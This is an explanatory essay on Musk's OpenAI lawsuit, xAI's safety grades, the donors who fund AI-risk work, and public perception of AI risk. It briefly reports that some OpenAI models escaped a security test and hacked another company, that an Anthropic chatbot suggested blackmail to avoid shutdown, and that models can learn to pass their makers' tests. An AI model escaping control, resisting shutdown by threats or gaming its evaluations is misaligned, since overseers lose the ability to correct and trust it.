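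Some of the evidence helped Musk. In a journal entry from November 2017, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a different kind of company within months. The judge cited this entry in January when she allowed the case to go to trial. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The Next Web reported that five witnesses described Altman as dishonest. Altman admitted that he had "told the occasional lie".

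OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit arm, on condition that he controlled it, and that he sued only after founding a competitor. Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, did not support his account of the founding commitments. Altman testified that the founders did not think AGI should be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Altman has an obvious interest in saying this, but Sutskever and Brockman made the same complaint in their 2017 emails, long before the lawsuit.

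On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so Musk had to show that he could not have known about the harm before 2021. He testified that he understood it fully only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. But OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had publicly invested its first $1 billion that year. The judge said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

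The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, because the first question on the verdict form was about the time limit and they stopped there (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which is roughly fair. He also wrote that nobody who had followed the case in detail could doubt that the two men had stolen a charity, but that is his opinion, and no court has endorsed it.

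He also announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because he thought the decision set a precedent for looting charities (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No news report appears to confirm that he filed it. In July, xAI appealed to the same court in a separate case, in which it had accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through former employees (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A judge had dismissed that claim because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used any trade secrets (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

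### xAI and its safety record

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. According to Nevada business records, he had already incorporated the company on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he was reportedly recruiting researchers in February. Several commentators, including Das (2023) in *Halting AI*, accused him of an ulterior motive, since a pause would hold back OpenAI while he caught up.

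Musk did not strictly break the terms of the letter, which concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The six-month pause would have ended in September, and xAI did not release its first model, Grok, until November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests, though Fortune's *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech* (2023) reported that Musk was already describing it as the best in some respects. Still, anyone reading the signatures in March would have wanted to know that one of the most famous signatories had just registered an AI company.

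Musk thinks AI could destroy civilisation, but outside assessors have rated safety at his own company, xAI, poorly. In July 2025 FLI published grades from a panel of independent experts, who gave xAI a D overall and Anthropic the best grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. That summer the nonprofit SaferAI scored xAI's risk management at 18%, compared with 35% for Anthropic. FLI had little reason to be hard on Musk, because it had distributed his grants and, according to Carrier Management (2023), his foundation was its biggest contributor when the pause letter appeared.

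Grok's behaviour fits the grades. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Neither episode was close to an existential risk, but both suggest that xAI released systems without testing them carefully, which would matter much more with a more capable system. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi judged Musk more confused than ever about alignment, calling his ideas "confused at best". In early 2026 Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which now runs it under the name SpaceXAI. Both sets of grades predate the merger.

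### What Musk says now

Musk has continued to warn about the dangers of AI while running an AI company. In September 2023, he told American senators that AI could do great good but might also destroy civilisation (Edgerton, 2023). In October 2024, while xAI was looking for investors, he called AI "a significant existential threat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

Musk became more fatalistic in 2026. In July he told The Economist that humans would no longer be in control in ten years and advised people to enjoy the ride, according to the summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The interview was recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a security test and hacked another company (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026).

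The following month he told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cited The Information's report of these remarks and asked why it should matter who builds first if nobody can stay in control. Musk could answer that whoever builds the system first might choose its values even if they can't give it orders afterwards, and he has said that he wants to make sure humans are at least "along for the ride". But the builder would need to know how to give an AI lasting values, which is the unsolved problem of alignment.

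On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking leading developers to leave more time between major advances. Musk posted within hours that he agreed. Wheatley described the support from Musk and Sam Altman as a rare moment of agreement among three fierce competitors (*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Musk also reminded people that he had compared AI to nuclear weapons twelve years earlier (РИА Новости, *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия*, 2026).

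Headlines had implied that Musk agreed with Amodei more than he did. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September, Musk said he shared Amodei's view of how serious the risk was but was not endorsing a particular plan for regulation. The fullest record is a partial transcript in Chinese, published by 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. In it, Musk says the danger from AI is already very great and may grow exponentially as models improve. He also thought that any sufficiently intelligent model seemed to try to escape its restrictions. At the same event, he joked that everyone was going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

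ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported Musk's proposal that AI companies test each other's models. Before releasing a model, a company would let its competitors run safety tests on it, and they would raise the alarm if they found a problem. Musk argued that developers stop noticing their own mistakes, and that a model can learn to pass its maker's tests without becoming safer. Companies could check the testers' activity logs to make sure nobody was copying the model.

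Competitors would be motivated to find faults, but also to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a company that would soon be testing them in return. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. Altman had just promised a stronger measure, giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

Musk's view of how to manage AI risk has changed much more than his view of the risk itself. In 2017 he wanted governments to step in quickly. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he wanted leading companies to hold a call every few weeks and review each other's models, with government as a last resort. At the summit he compared this to the American film industry, which rated its own films to avoid government intervention, though he accepted that Congress might eventually create a regulator. The change suits Musk's interests, since he now owns a company that a regulator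 would oversee. It may also reflect how little governments did after 2017.

He also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for telling the public there was a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted (凤凰网, *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*, 2026). The criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to what Musk was doing in October 2024.

### Did worry about AI speed AI up?

Some people concerned about AI risk believe their own movement brought dangerous AI closer, because fear of AI led people to found laboratories that then competed with each other. If they are right, the harm that the warnings of 2014 did through OpenAI may outweigh the good done by the safety grants.

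There is strong evidence that worry about AI's dangers led to the founding of OpenAI. The founders gave the same reason in private emails as in public, and neither Musk nor Altman disputed it in court. Musk's importance is less certain. Altman had proposed the laboratory, and other donors gave about two-thirds of the money, so a smaller OpenAI might have existed without Musk. But his fame and his promise to cover any shortfall helped persuade researchers to turn down very large salaries elsewhere.

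OpenAI also pushed its competitors to move faster. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a fluent chatbot that it did not release to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red". They announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and merged the company's two main AI laboratories the following spring. The competition then attracted more money and more companies, including Musk's.

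People worried about AI also founded or funded some of the other competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely over safety concerns, and Musk and Tallinn were among DeepMind's first investors. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that AI was becoming dangerous. Each was then running a company founded partly out of fear that others would build AI badly.

Safety research also contributed to the development of AI products. Paul Christiano, one of FLI's 2015 grant winners, later worked at OpenAI and led research there and with DeepMind on training AI systems from human judgments of their behaviour. He meant this work as a step towards alignment. OpenAI then used the method to turn a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions, and ChatGPT would have been a much worse product without it.

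The usual reply is that large companies would have built similar AI anyway. They had the chips, the data and the money, and most of them had never heard of AI alignment. Many of OpenAI's best researchers would otherwise have worked for Google, as Sutskever had. This is a good argument that AI would have advanced even if Musk and Altman had done nothing, but a weaker one that it would have advanced as quickly. Google had a chatbot and chose not to release it, and its profitable search engine gave it good reason to keep waiting.

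Nobody appears to have measured how much OpenAI sped up AI, so any figure is a guess. It probably brought forward the public race between chatbots by a year or two, and the underlying research by less. A year could matter a great deal if safety researchers needed it, but the early release of weaker systems also gave them something real to study and gave the public and politicians some warning. Worry about AI therefore probably sped up its development, but whether this did net harm depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

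Competition also changed OpenAI. In court, its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Its founders had made it a nonprofit so that it would not need to make money, but within four years they concluded that it could not compete without investors. Musk's decision to stop funding it may have hastened this change, but he had given only $38 million, compared with Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion, so his continued support would hardly have prevented it.

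### Concern or rivalry?

Most of Musk's conduct is consistent with both fear of AI and a desire to cripple a competitor. Either motive, for example, would give him a reason to want OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. His motives are easier to judge from cases where the two would have led him to act differently.

Musk had been warning about AI for more than a year before he had a laboratory to promote. Between 2015 and 2017 he donated tens of millions of dollars to OpenAI and received no shares. In August 2024 he supported a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed and that would also have applied to his own company, xAI. Rivalry alone does not easily explain these actions, although distrust of Google could partly explain the donations.

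The best evidence against him is xAI's safety record. He could have done better testing with some money and a few more weeks, but he did less of it than the competitors he accuses of recklessness. His lawsuits are also evidence against him. AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he asked to drop his claims against Apple in a dispute over its App Store but kept those against OpenAI in the same case.

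Most of the record fits the explanation that Musk sincerely believes AI is dangerous and believes at least as strongly that he should be in charge of it. This explains his investment in DeepMind, his demands in 2017, his departure when he did not get his way, and his speech at Cursor. It doesn't fully explain the carelessness at xAI, unless he has come to think that precautions make little difference. His proposal for mutual testing offers a fairly easy way to find out whether he has. Musk says companies can start now without waiting for any government, so he could begin by letting OpenAI and Anthropic test the next version of Grok before he releases it.

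## Who else has paid for work on AI risk, and what has the money steered?

Musk's $10 million is now a small part of what wealthy people outside AI have given. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which spends mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money and made about $400 million in AI grants in 2025. Donors have strongly influenced what safety researchers study and who enters the field. Critics also accuse them of manufacturing the public's worry about AI, but the evidence for that is weak, and the best-known estimate of the money involved includes a lot of money that nobody had spent. Several donors own shares in AI companies, which is a better reason for suspicion.

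### The main donors

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid for some of the earliest work. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe him as the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind. A charity set up to think about superintelligence thus helped the first company that set out to build AGI find funding, five years before OpenAI was founded. Thiel has since turned against the field. In lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as the kind of person who might be the Antichrist, because Yudkowsky wanted to halt a technology.

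Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the Puerto Rico conference, now gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $35 million in 2025. Advisers recommend the grants and Tallinn pays for them. In 2026 Moskovitz paid for some of them too. The fund lists $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Moskovitz for Atlas Computing. It lists $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who use them.

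Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, had put $330 million into AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and has sped up its giving since. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that OpenAI later brought in to analyse a security breach. That grant is more than four times the combined value of the two rounds of research that Musk paid for. AI still accounts for a minority of the couple's giving. Coefficient has given away $7 billion in all, much of it for global health and animal welfare. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments to GiveWell's recommended health programmes at $4.5 billion over three years.

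Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the largest single gift. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. That was more than sixty times Musk's pledge. The coins were Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent Buterin half the supply without asking him. Selling that many coins lowers the price, so FLI probably received less in dollars. It put part of the money into an endowment, and it no longer needs to please Musk or anyone else to survive.

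The Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lasted less than nine months. He announced in February 2022 that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to reduce dangers to humanity's long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million, only some of it for AI. FTX collapsed in November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some grantees never received their money, and others worried that FTX's creditors would want it back. Other funders only partly filled the gap, according to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*.

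Eric Schmidt is a borderline case, since he ran Google until 2011 and was still its executive chairman when it bought DeepMind. His foundation, Schmidt Sciences, started a $10 million AI safety research programme in 2025. It also funds work that uses AI to speed up science.

### Shares in AI companies

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Schmidt and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures took part in that round. Macroscopic also invested in the next round and gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares two years later for about $1.3 billion.

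In a post on X, Bass (2026) valued the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He accused groups that live on the foundation's money of being unable to judge Anthropic independently, because they have too much at stake to let it fail. Bass called his post an audit, but no published accounts appear to confirm his figures.

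His argument does not need exact figures, because Coefficient plainly has more to give away if AI companies prosper. But greed explains the donors' behaviour badly. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that some of the investment gains will pay for mosquito nets, and many grantees want strict regulation, which would probably make the shares less valuable. A likelier problem is that the donors hesitate to fund anything that would seriously hurt Anthropic, a company full of people they know and trust. Campos and Schiff raise this possibility, and compare the field's social life to one in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. Campos is himself part of the field, as the founder of SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored xAI's risk management.

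Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how close the ties between funders and AI labs could be. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing those relationships when it announced the grant, but disclosure doesn't guarantee that a decision is impartial.

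People in the field still argue about whether the grant did harm. Critics think it helped OpenAI speed up AI. Moskovitz and others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, and that the grant bought some influence over safety. But $30 million was a large sum at the time, given how little of its promised $1 billion OpenAI had received, and they probably underrate it.

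### Choosing topics and paying salaries

A funder can steer research by announcing what it will pay for, without telling researchers what to conclude. On its *Project Tailwind* website, Coefficient Giving invites founders to start organisations to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient also opened a $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. By the site's estimate, 68% of Coefficient's AI safety spending in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave). The site is compiled by machine, so the percentage may be wrong, but it fits the field's turn towards testing.

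In 2015, many of FLI's grants went instead to mathematical work on how a machine could learn what people want. Coefficient's preferences are one reason for the change. Another is that powerful AI systems were available to test by 2024, and any sensible funder would have paid for some testing.

Donors had even more freedom to decide who entered the field, because universities offered no degree in AI safety and few jobs. Open Philanthropy paid $140,382 for a series of bootcamps called ML4Good, $100,000 for a Berkeley course on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and $461,069 to Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy. These grants are small, but a few weeks of training can decide a 23-year-old's career when the same funder also pays for the jobs that follow. Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of the alumni of MATS, one of the main training programmes,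 work on alignment. Many would have tried to anyway, since applicants are already interested in the field.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right. Governments have struggled to keep technical staff, and few companies would pay outsiders to study how their products might escape control. Donors have also paid for staff who work in government, which is a more delicate use of the money.

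Researchers who disagree with Coefficient have few other funders to approach. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient among the safety group's principal supporters, along with Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund. An applicant whose idea does not appeal to those three would find it hard to raise a similar amount.

### Reporters and YouTube stars

Some donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center funds reporters to cover AI at established newsrooms for up to two years. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and TIME among the hosts, and says the resulting coverage treats AI "as a slow-motion apocalypse". In October 2026 a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement said it would spend $10 million on AI journalism (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).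 Donors can influence coverage without dictating what reporters write, because a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will run more stories about AI, and whoever pays can favour applicants who take the risks seriously.

Funding for online video is newer. For about a decade, rich donors had concentrated on persuading elite institutions, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a shift towards the general public. FLI started a fund for online creators in 2025, has supported 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time be about AI's effects on society.

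Such payments buy a large audience cheaply. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. A video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. Sponsoring a show does not always persuade its presenter. *SciShow*'s Hank Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

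The incentives of online video worry even a sympathetic observer. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the audience at a Frame event about one that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. To attract more viewers, Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

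### What adds up to $2.879 billion?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology and the media, has tried for years to add up the funding for work on AI risk. In a 2023 Techdirt article reviewing what she called the year of AI panic, she estimated the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. By late 2025 her estimate was more than $1 billion, and in October 2026 it was $2.879 billion, with about 71% from Coefficient Giving.

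Weiss-Blatt reached the latest total by adding past grants, transfers between organisations, recommendations to donors and projected commitments. Only the past grants are clearly money spent on AI risk. Including transfers can count the same dollars twice. In 2025, FLI gave $25,025,000 to set up a related organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, according to the grants database Kindora. Adding up Buterin's gift to FLI, this transfer and the new foundation's own grants would count some of his money three times. A recommended grant is also counted twice if the donor who pays for it is on the list, as Tallinn would be. Projected commitments may never become grants, as happened with the Future Fund.

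Coefficient's 71% comes to about $2.04 billion, which its known spending does not reach:

| Coefficient's grants for AI risk | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | $330 million |
| 2024 | $50 million |
| 2025 | $400 million |
| All years to the end of 2025 | $780 million |
| 2026 | at most $1 billion |

The 2024 figure comes from Longterm Wiki and may be too low. The 2026 limit is based on Coefficient's other commitments. Smith reported that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion to all causes that year, and Reid announced that $1 billion of the 2026 money was reserved for GiveWell's recommendations, which would leave at most $1 billion for AI. If Coefficient spent all of that on AI, at an even rate through the year, it had spent a total of about $1.5 billion on AI risk by October. At least $500 million of what Weiss-Blatt attributes to Coefficient would then be money it had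 not yet spent or money she had counted more than once.

Total spending across the field had reached an estimated $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion by the end of 2025. The estimate includes about $150 million from other funders in 2025 and a guess of a few hundred million dollars for earlier years, but excludes whatever remains in FLI's endowment. By October 2026 the total may have been about $2 billion. Weiss-Blatt's figure is therefore too high as a measure of money spent, though not absurdly so, and the rapid growth she describes is real.

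A 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, gave much larger figures. It claimed that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient has given only $7 billion to all causes since 2011, so any total near $5.9 billion would have to include a great deal of money for causes such as malaria nets and chicken welfare.

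### Did donors manufacture the worry?

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then a White House adviser on AI, argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, and he cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence, according to Fortune (2025). Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group tied to the industry's main political campaign, told the New York Post much the same thing.

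Donors have openly tried to make people more worried. But Weiss-Blatt's total is a poor measure of how much they spent on this, because most of it went to researchers, training courses and policy institutes that the public has never heard of. FLI's fund for creators costs $1.2 million a year. Even with the $10 million for journalism and the paid videos, spending aimed directly at the public probably amounts to tens of millions of dollars, nearly all of it since 2025.

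People's worries about AI also mostly do not match what the donors were paying for, which is some evidence that the donors did not manufacture them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic would presumably have preferred the opposite result. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though data centres were never the safety donors' main subject.

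Extinction became a popular subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post. Millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Donors deserve some credit or blame, because they had spent years paying for the institutes and forums where such discussions became normal. But people listened only after an AI company's own researcher resigned, and donors could not have bought that effect with advertising.

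Coefficient declined to answer the Inquirer's questions, and Tallinn did not respond. Berger gave Smith a fuller reply, saying that philanthropy should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but neither a majority of voters nor a market behind them, such as global health. He said Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when the subject seemed much weirder, because even a low probability of such a big outcome justified the attention. He rejected the idea that his organisation serves one company, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also thought that recent events had made Coefficient's early bets "look quite prescient". That is a fair answer to the charge that the danger was invented, but not to the objection that a handful of people chose which dangers to study.

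Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. He added that many advocates risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies. His complaint is almost the opposite of Sacks's, and the donors' investments make it more plausible than Sacks's.

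### The money on the other side

AI companies have far more money than their critics. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was more than three times Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field, and SpaceX paid twenty times that total for Cursor. But buying a company or a data centre does not change anyone's opinion of AI, so political spending is a fairer comparison.

The main campaign against strict regulation is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Like Moskovitz, Andreessen and Horowitz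 do not build AI but have a stake in companies that do, in their case through their venture capital firm. Their conflict of interest is more direct than his, because the looser rules they are paying to promote could make their investments more valuable.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had just reported a quarter without any new donations, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety. Brockman had withdrawn a second $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Meanwhile, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

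The safety side therefore seems to have outspent its main opponent. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Curi's includes personal donations, and some of the safety money also came from insiders. Public First, the largest safety network, has received $1 million from Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of that money went to elections. Still, people who defend the donors by citing Leading the Future's $100 million confuse money available with money spent, as Weiss-Blatt does.

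Neither network's spending achieved much. Together they spent over $21 million on one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". By October, Leading the Future was giving $200,000 to help a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

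AI super PACs on both sides spent a combined $79 million on 68 congressional seats, less than half of what the cryptocurrency industry spent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the candidates backed by crypto and AI committees won the races they would have won anyway, while most of the committees' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

### A field with few funders

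Scholars who study the field object less to the amount of money than to how few people control it. Campos and Schiff argue that relying on a few wealthy donors exposes the movement to those donors' misfortunes and misdeeds, as Bankman-Fried's collapse showed. They also think that early funders framed AI risk as a technical problem for experts, which left ordinary people with little to do. Climate campaigners and animal-welfare groups instead built broad public support, which brought protests and small donations. The paid videos are partly a late attempt to build similar support.

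Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is much harsher. He argues that the study of existential risk attracted the technology industry's money while favouring speculation about AI over disasters for which there is plenty of evidence, and that it serves the interests of the companies it claims to warn about. He is right that money and speculation grew together, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky held their views before they had rich backers. Donors chose to support these existing ideas, and other researchers' ideas about AI's harms received much less support.

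Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, believes that money for the opposing camps has hurt her own work. She told the Inquirer that it had polarised policymakers, who now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, and give too little attention to civil rights.

Funding for AI safety also depends on the AI industry's success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could reduce their giving at the same time as companies laid off their own safety staff.

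If there is no crash, builders of AI may soon replace outsiders as the main donors. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has gone public and pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Smith cites one estimate of $370 billion for the new charitable wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only part of it will go to AI safety, but 1% would be more than Weiss-Blatt's total for every donor since 2014. The founders' donations would give researchers reason to worry about offending them, as some now worry about offending an investor in Anthropic.

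## Did the warnings change how much attention AI risk gets?

On Twitter, people began to associate AI with existential risk around the end of 2014, when Musk and Hawking were making their best-known remarks. That is fairly good evidence that the warnings drew attention. But newspapers kept writing mostly about products, and eight years later only 7% of Americans in a small survey thought of AI when asked what could cause human extinction. The figure has since reached 34%, but new AI systems and real incidents seem to explain most of that rise better than anything a famous outsider said.

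### How a risk gets louder

Researchers often study changes like this with the *social amplification of risk* framework, which Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why people react strongly to some hazards that specialists consider minor and ignore others that kill many people. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to protests, new rules and years of trouble for the American nuclear industry. Radon gas causes thousands of lung cancers a year, but most householders never think about it.

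In the framework, the process usually starts with an event, such as an accident or a new scientific finding, which somebody turns into a message. The message passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, reporters, campaign groups, government agencies and people talking to their friends. Each station keeps some details, drops others and adds an interpretation, which can make the risk look larger or smaller. People who receive the message decide how serious the risk is, and some of them act by avoiding a product, demanding a law or starting an organisation. The effects of these actions, called ripples, can spread from one company to a whole industry and set off further messages.

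Much of what happened in 2014 fits this description, except that no accident set it off. The editors who cut "full" from Hawking's "full artificial intelligence" were an amplification station, and Musk's $10 million was a ripple. The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a correct level of concern about a risk. Epidemiologists can estimate that level for radon, but nobody can for extinction from AI. Evidence that famous people amplified concern about AI is therefore not evidence that they exaggerated the risk.

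### Twitter from 2007 to 2018

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when a significant link between AI and risk appeared and which kinds of risk people had in mind. They found that people mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this view became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They credited prominent speakers, whom they called the "real movers of the risk perception of AI so far", rather than actual disasters.

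The date of the change helps narrow down its cause. If the Independent article or Musk's recommendation of Bostrom's book had been enough to cause it, the change should have come in the spring or summer. Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon on 24 October, and Hawking spoke to the BBC on 2 December, so those two remarks are the most likely triggers. FLI's open letter, Musk's donation and Gates's answer on Reddit followed in January 2015 and may have sustained the attention. Quarterly dates cannot distinguish the effects of events only weeks apart.

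Neri and Cozman are probably right about disasters too. Automated systems had already failed in public. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push American share prices down about 9% and most of the way back up within an hour. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Neri and Cozman cite both episodes, but neither made existential risk a common subject on Twitter, and even a large trading loss does not look like a step towards human extinction.

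The paper has weaker evidence for what caused the change than for when it happened. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the perception spread would take a network analysis, which they left for a further study. Without one, it is clear that the tweets followed the speeches, but not that the speeches prompted them. Some people may have been reacting to Bostrom's book or to progress in AI. Twitter is also where Musk's influence should be greatest, since he posted there to a large following.

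Even the number of tweets may be a poor guide, because a simple count gives jokes about killer robots the same weight as expressions of fear. *What does the amplification of risk look like on Twitter*, a study of the public response to a tree disease in 2012, questions whether tweet volume reflects amplification at all.

Only some of Neri and Cozman's "experts" were experts on AI. Their references include Stuart Russell, an AI expert, but also the BBC's report on Hawking, a physicist. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied the warnings that prestigious people gave between 2014 and 2018. He thought their expertise in other fields was undeniable but that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable". If both papers are right, a speaker could draw attention to AI risk with a reputation earned in another field.

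### What newspapers wrote about

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any hopes or fears from a list.

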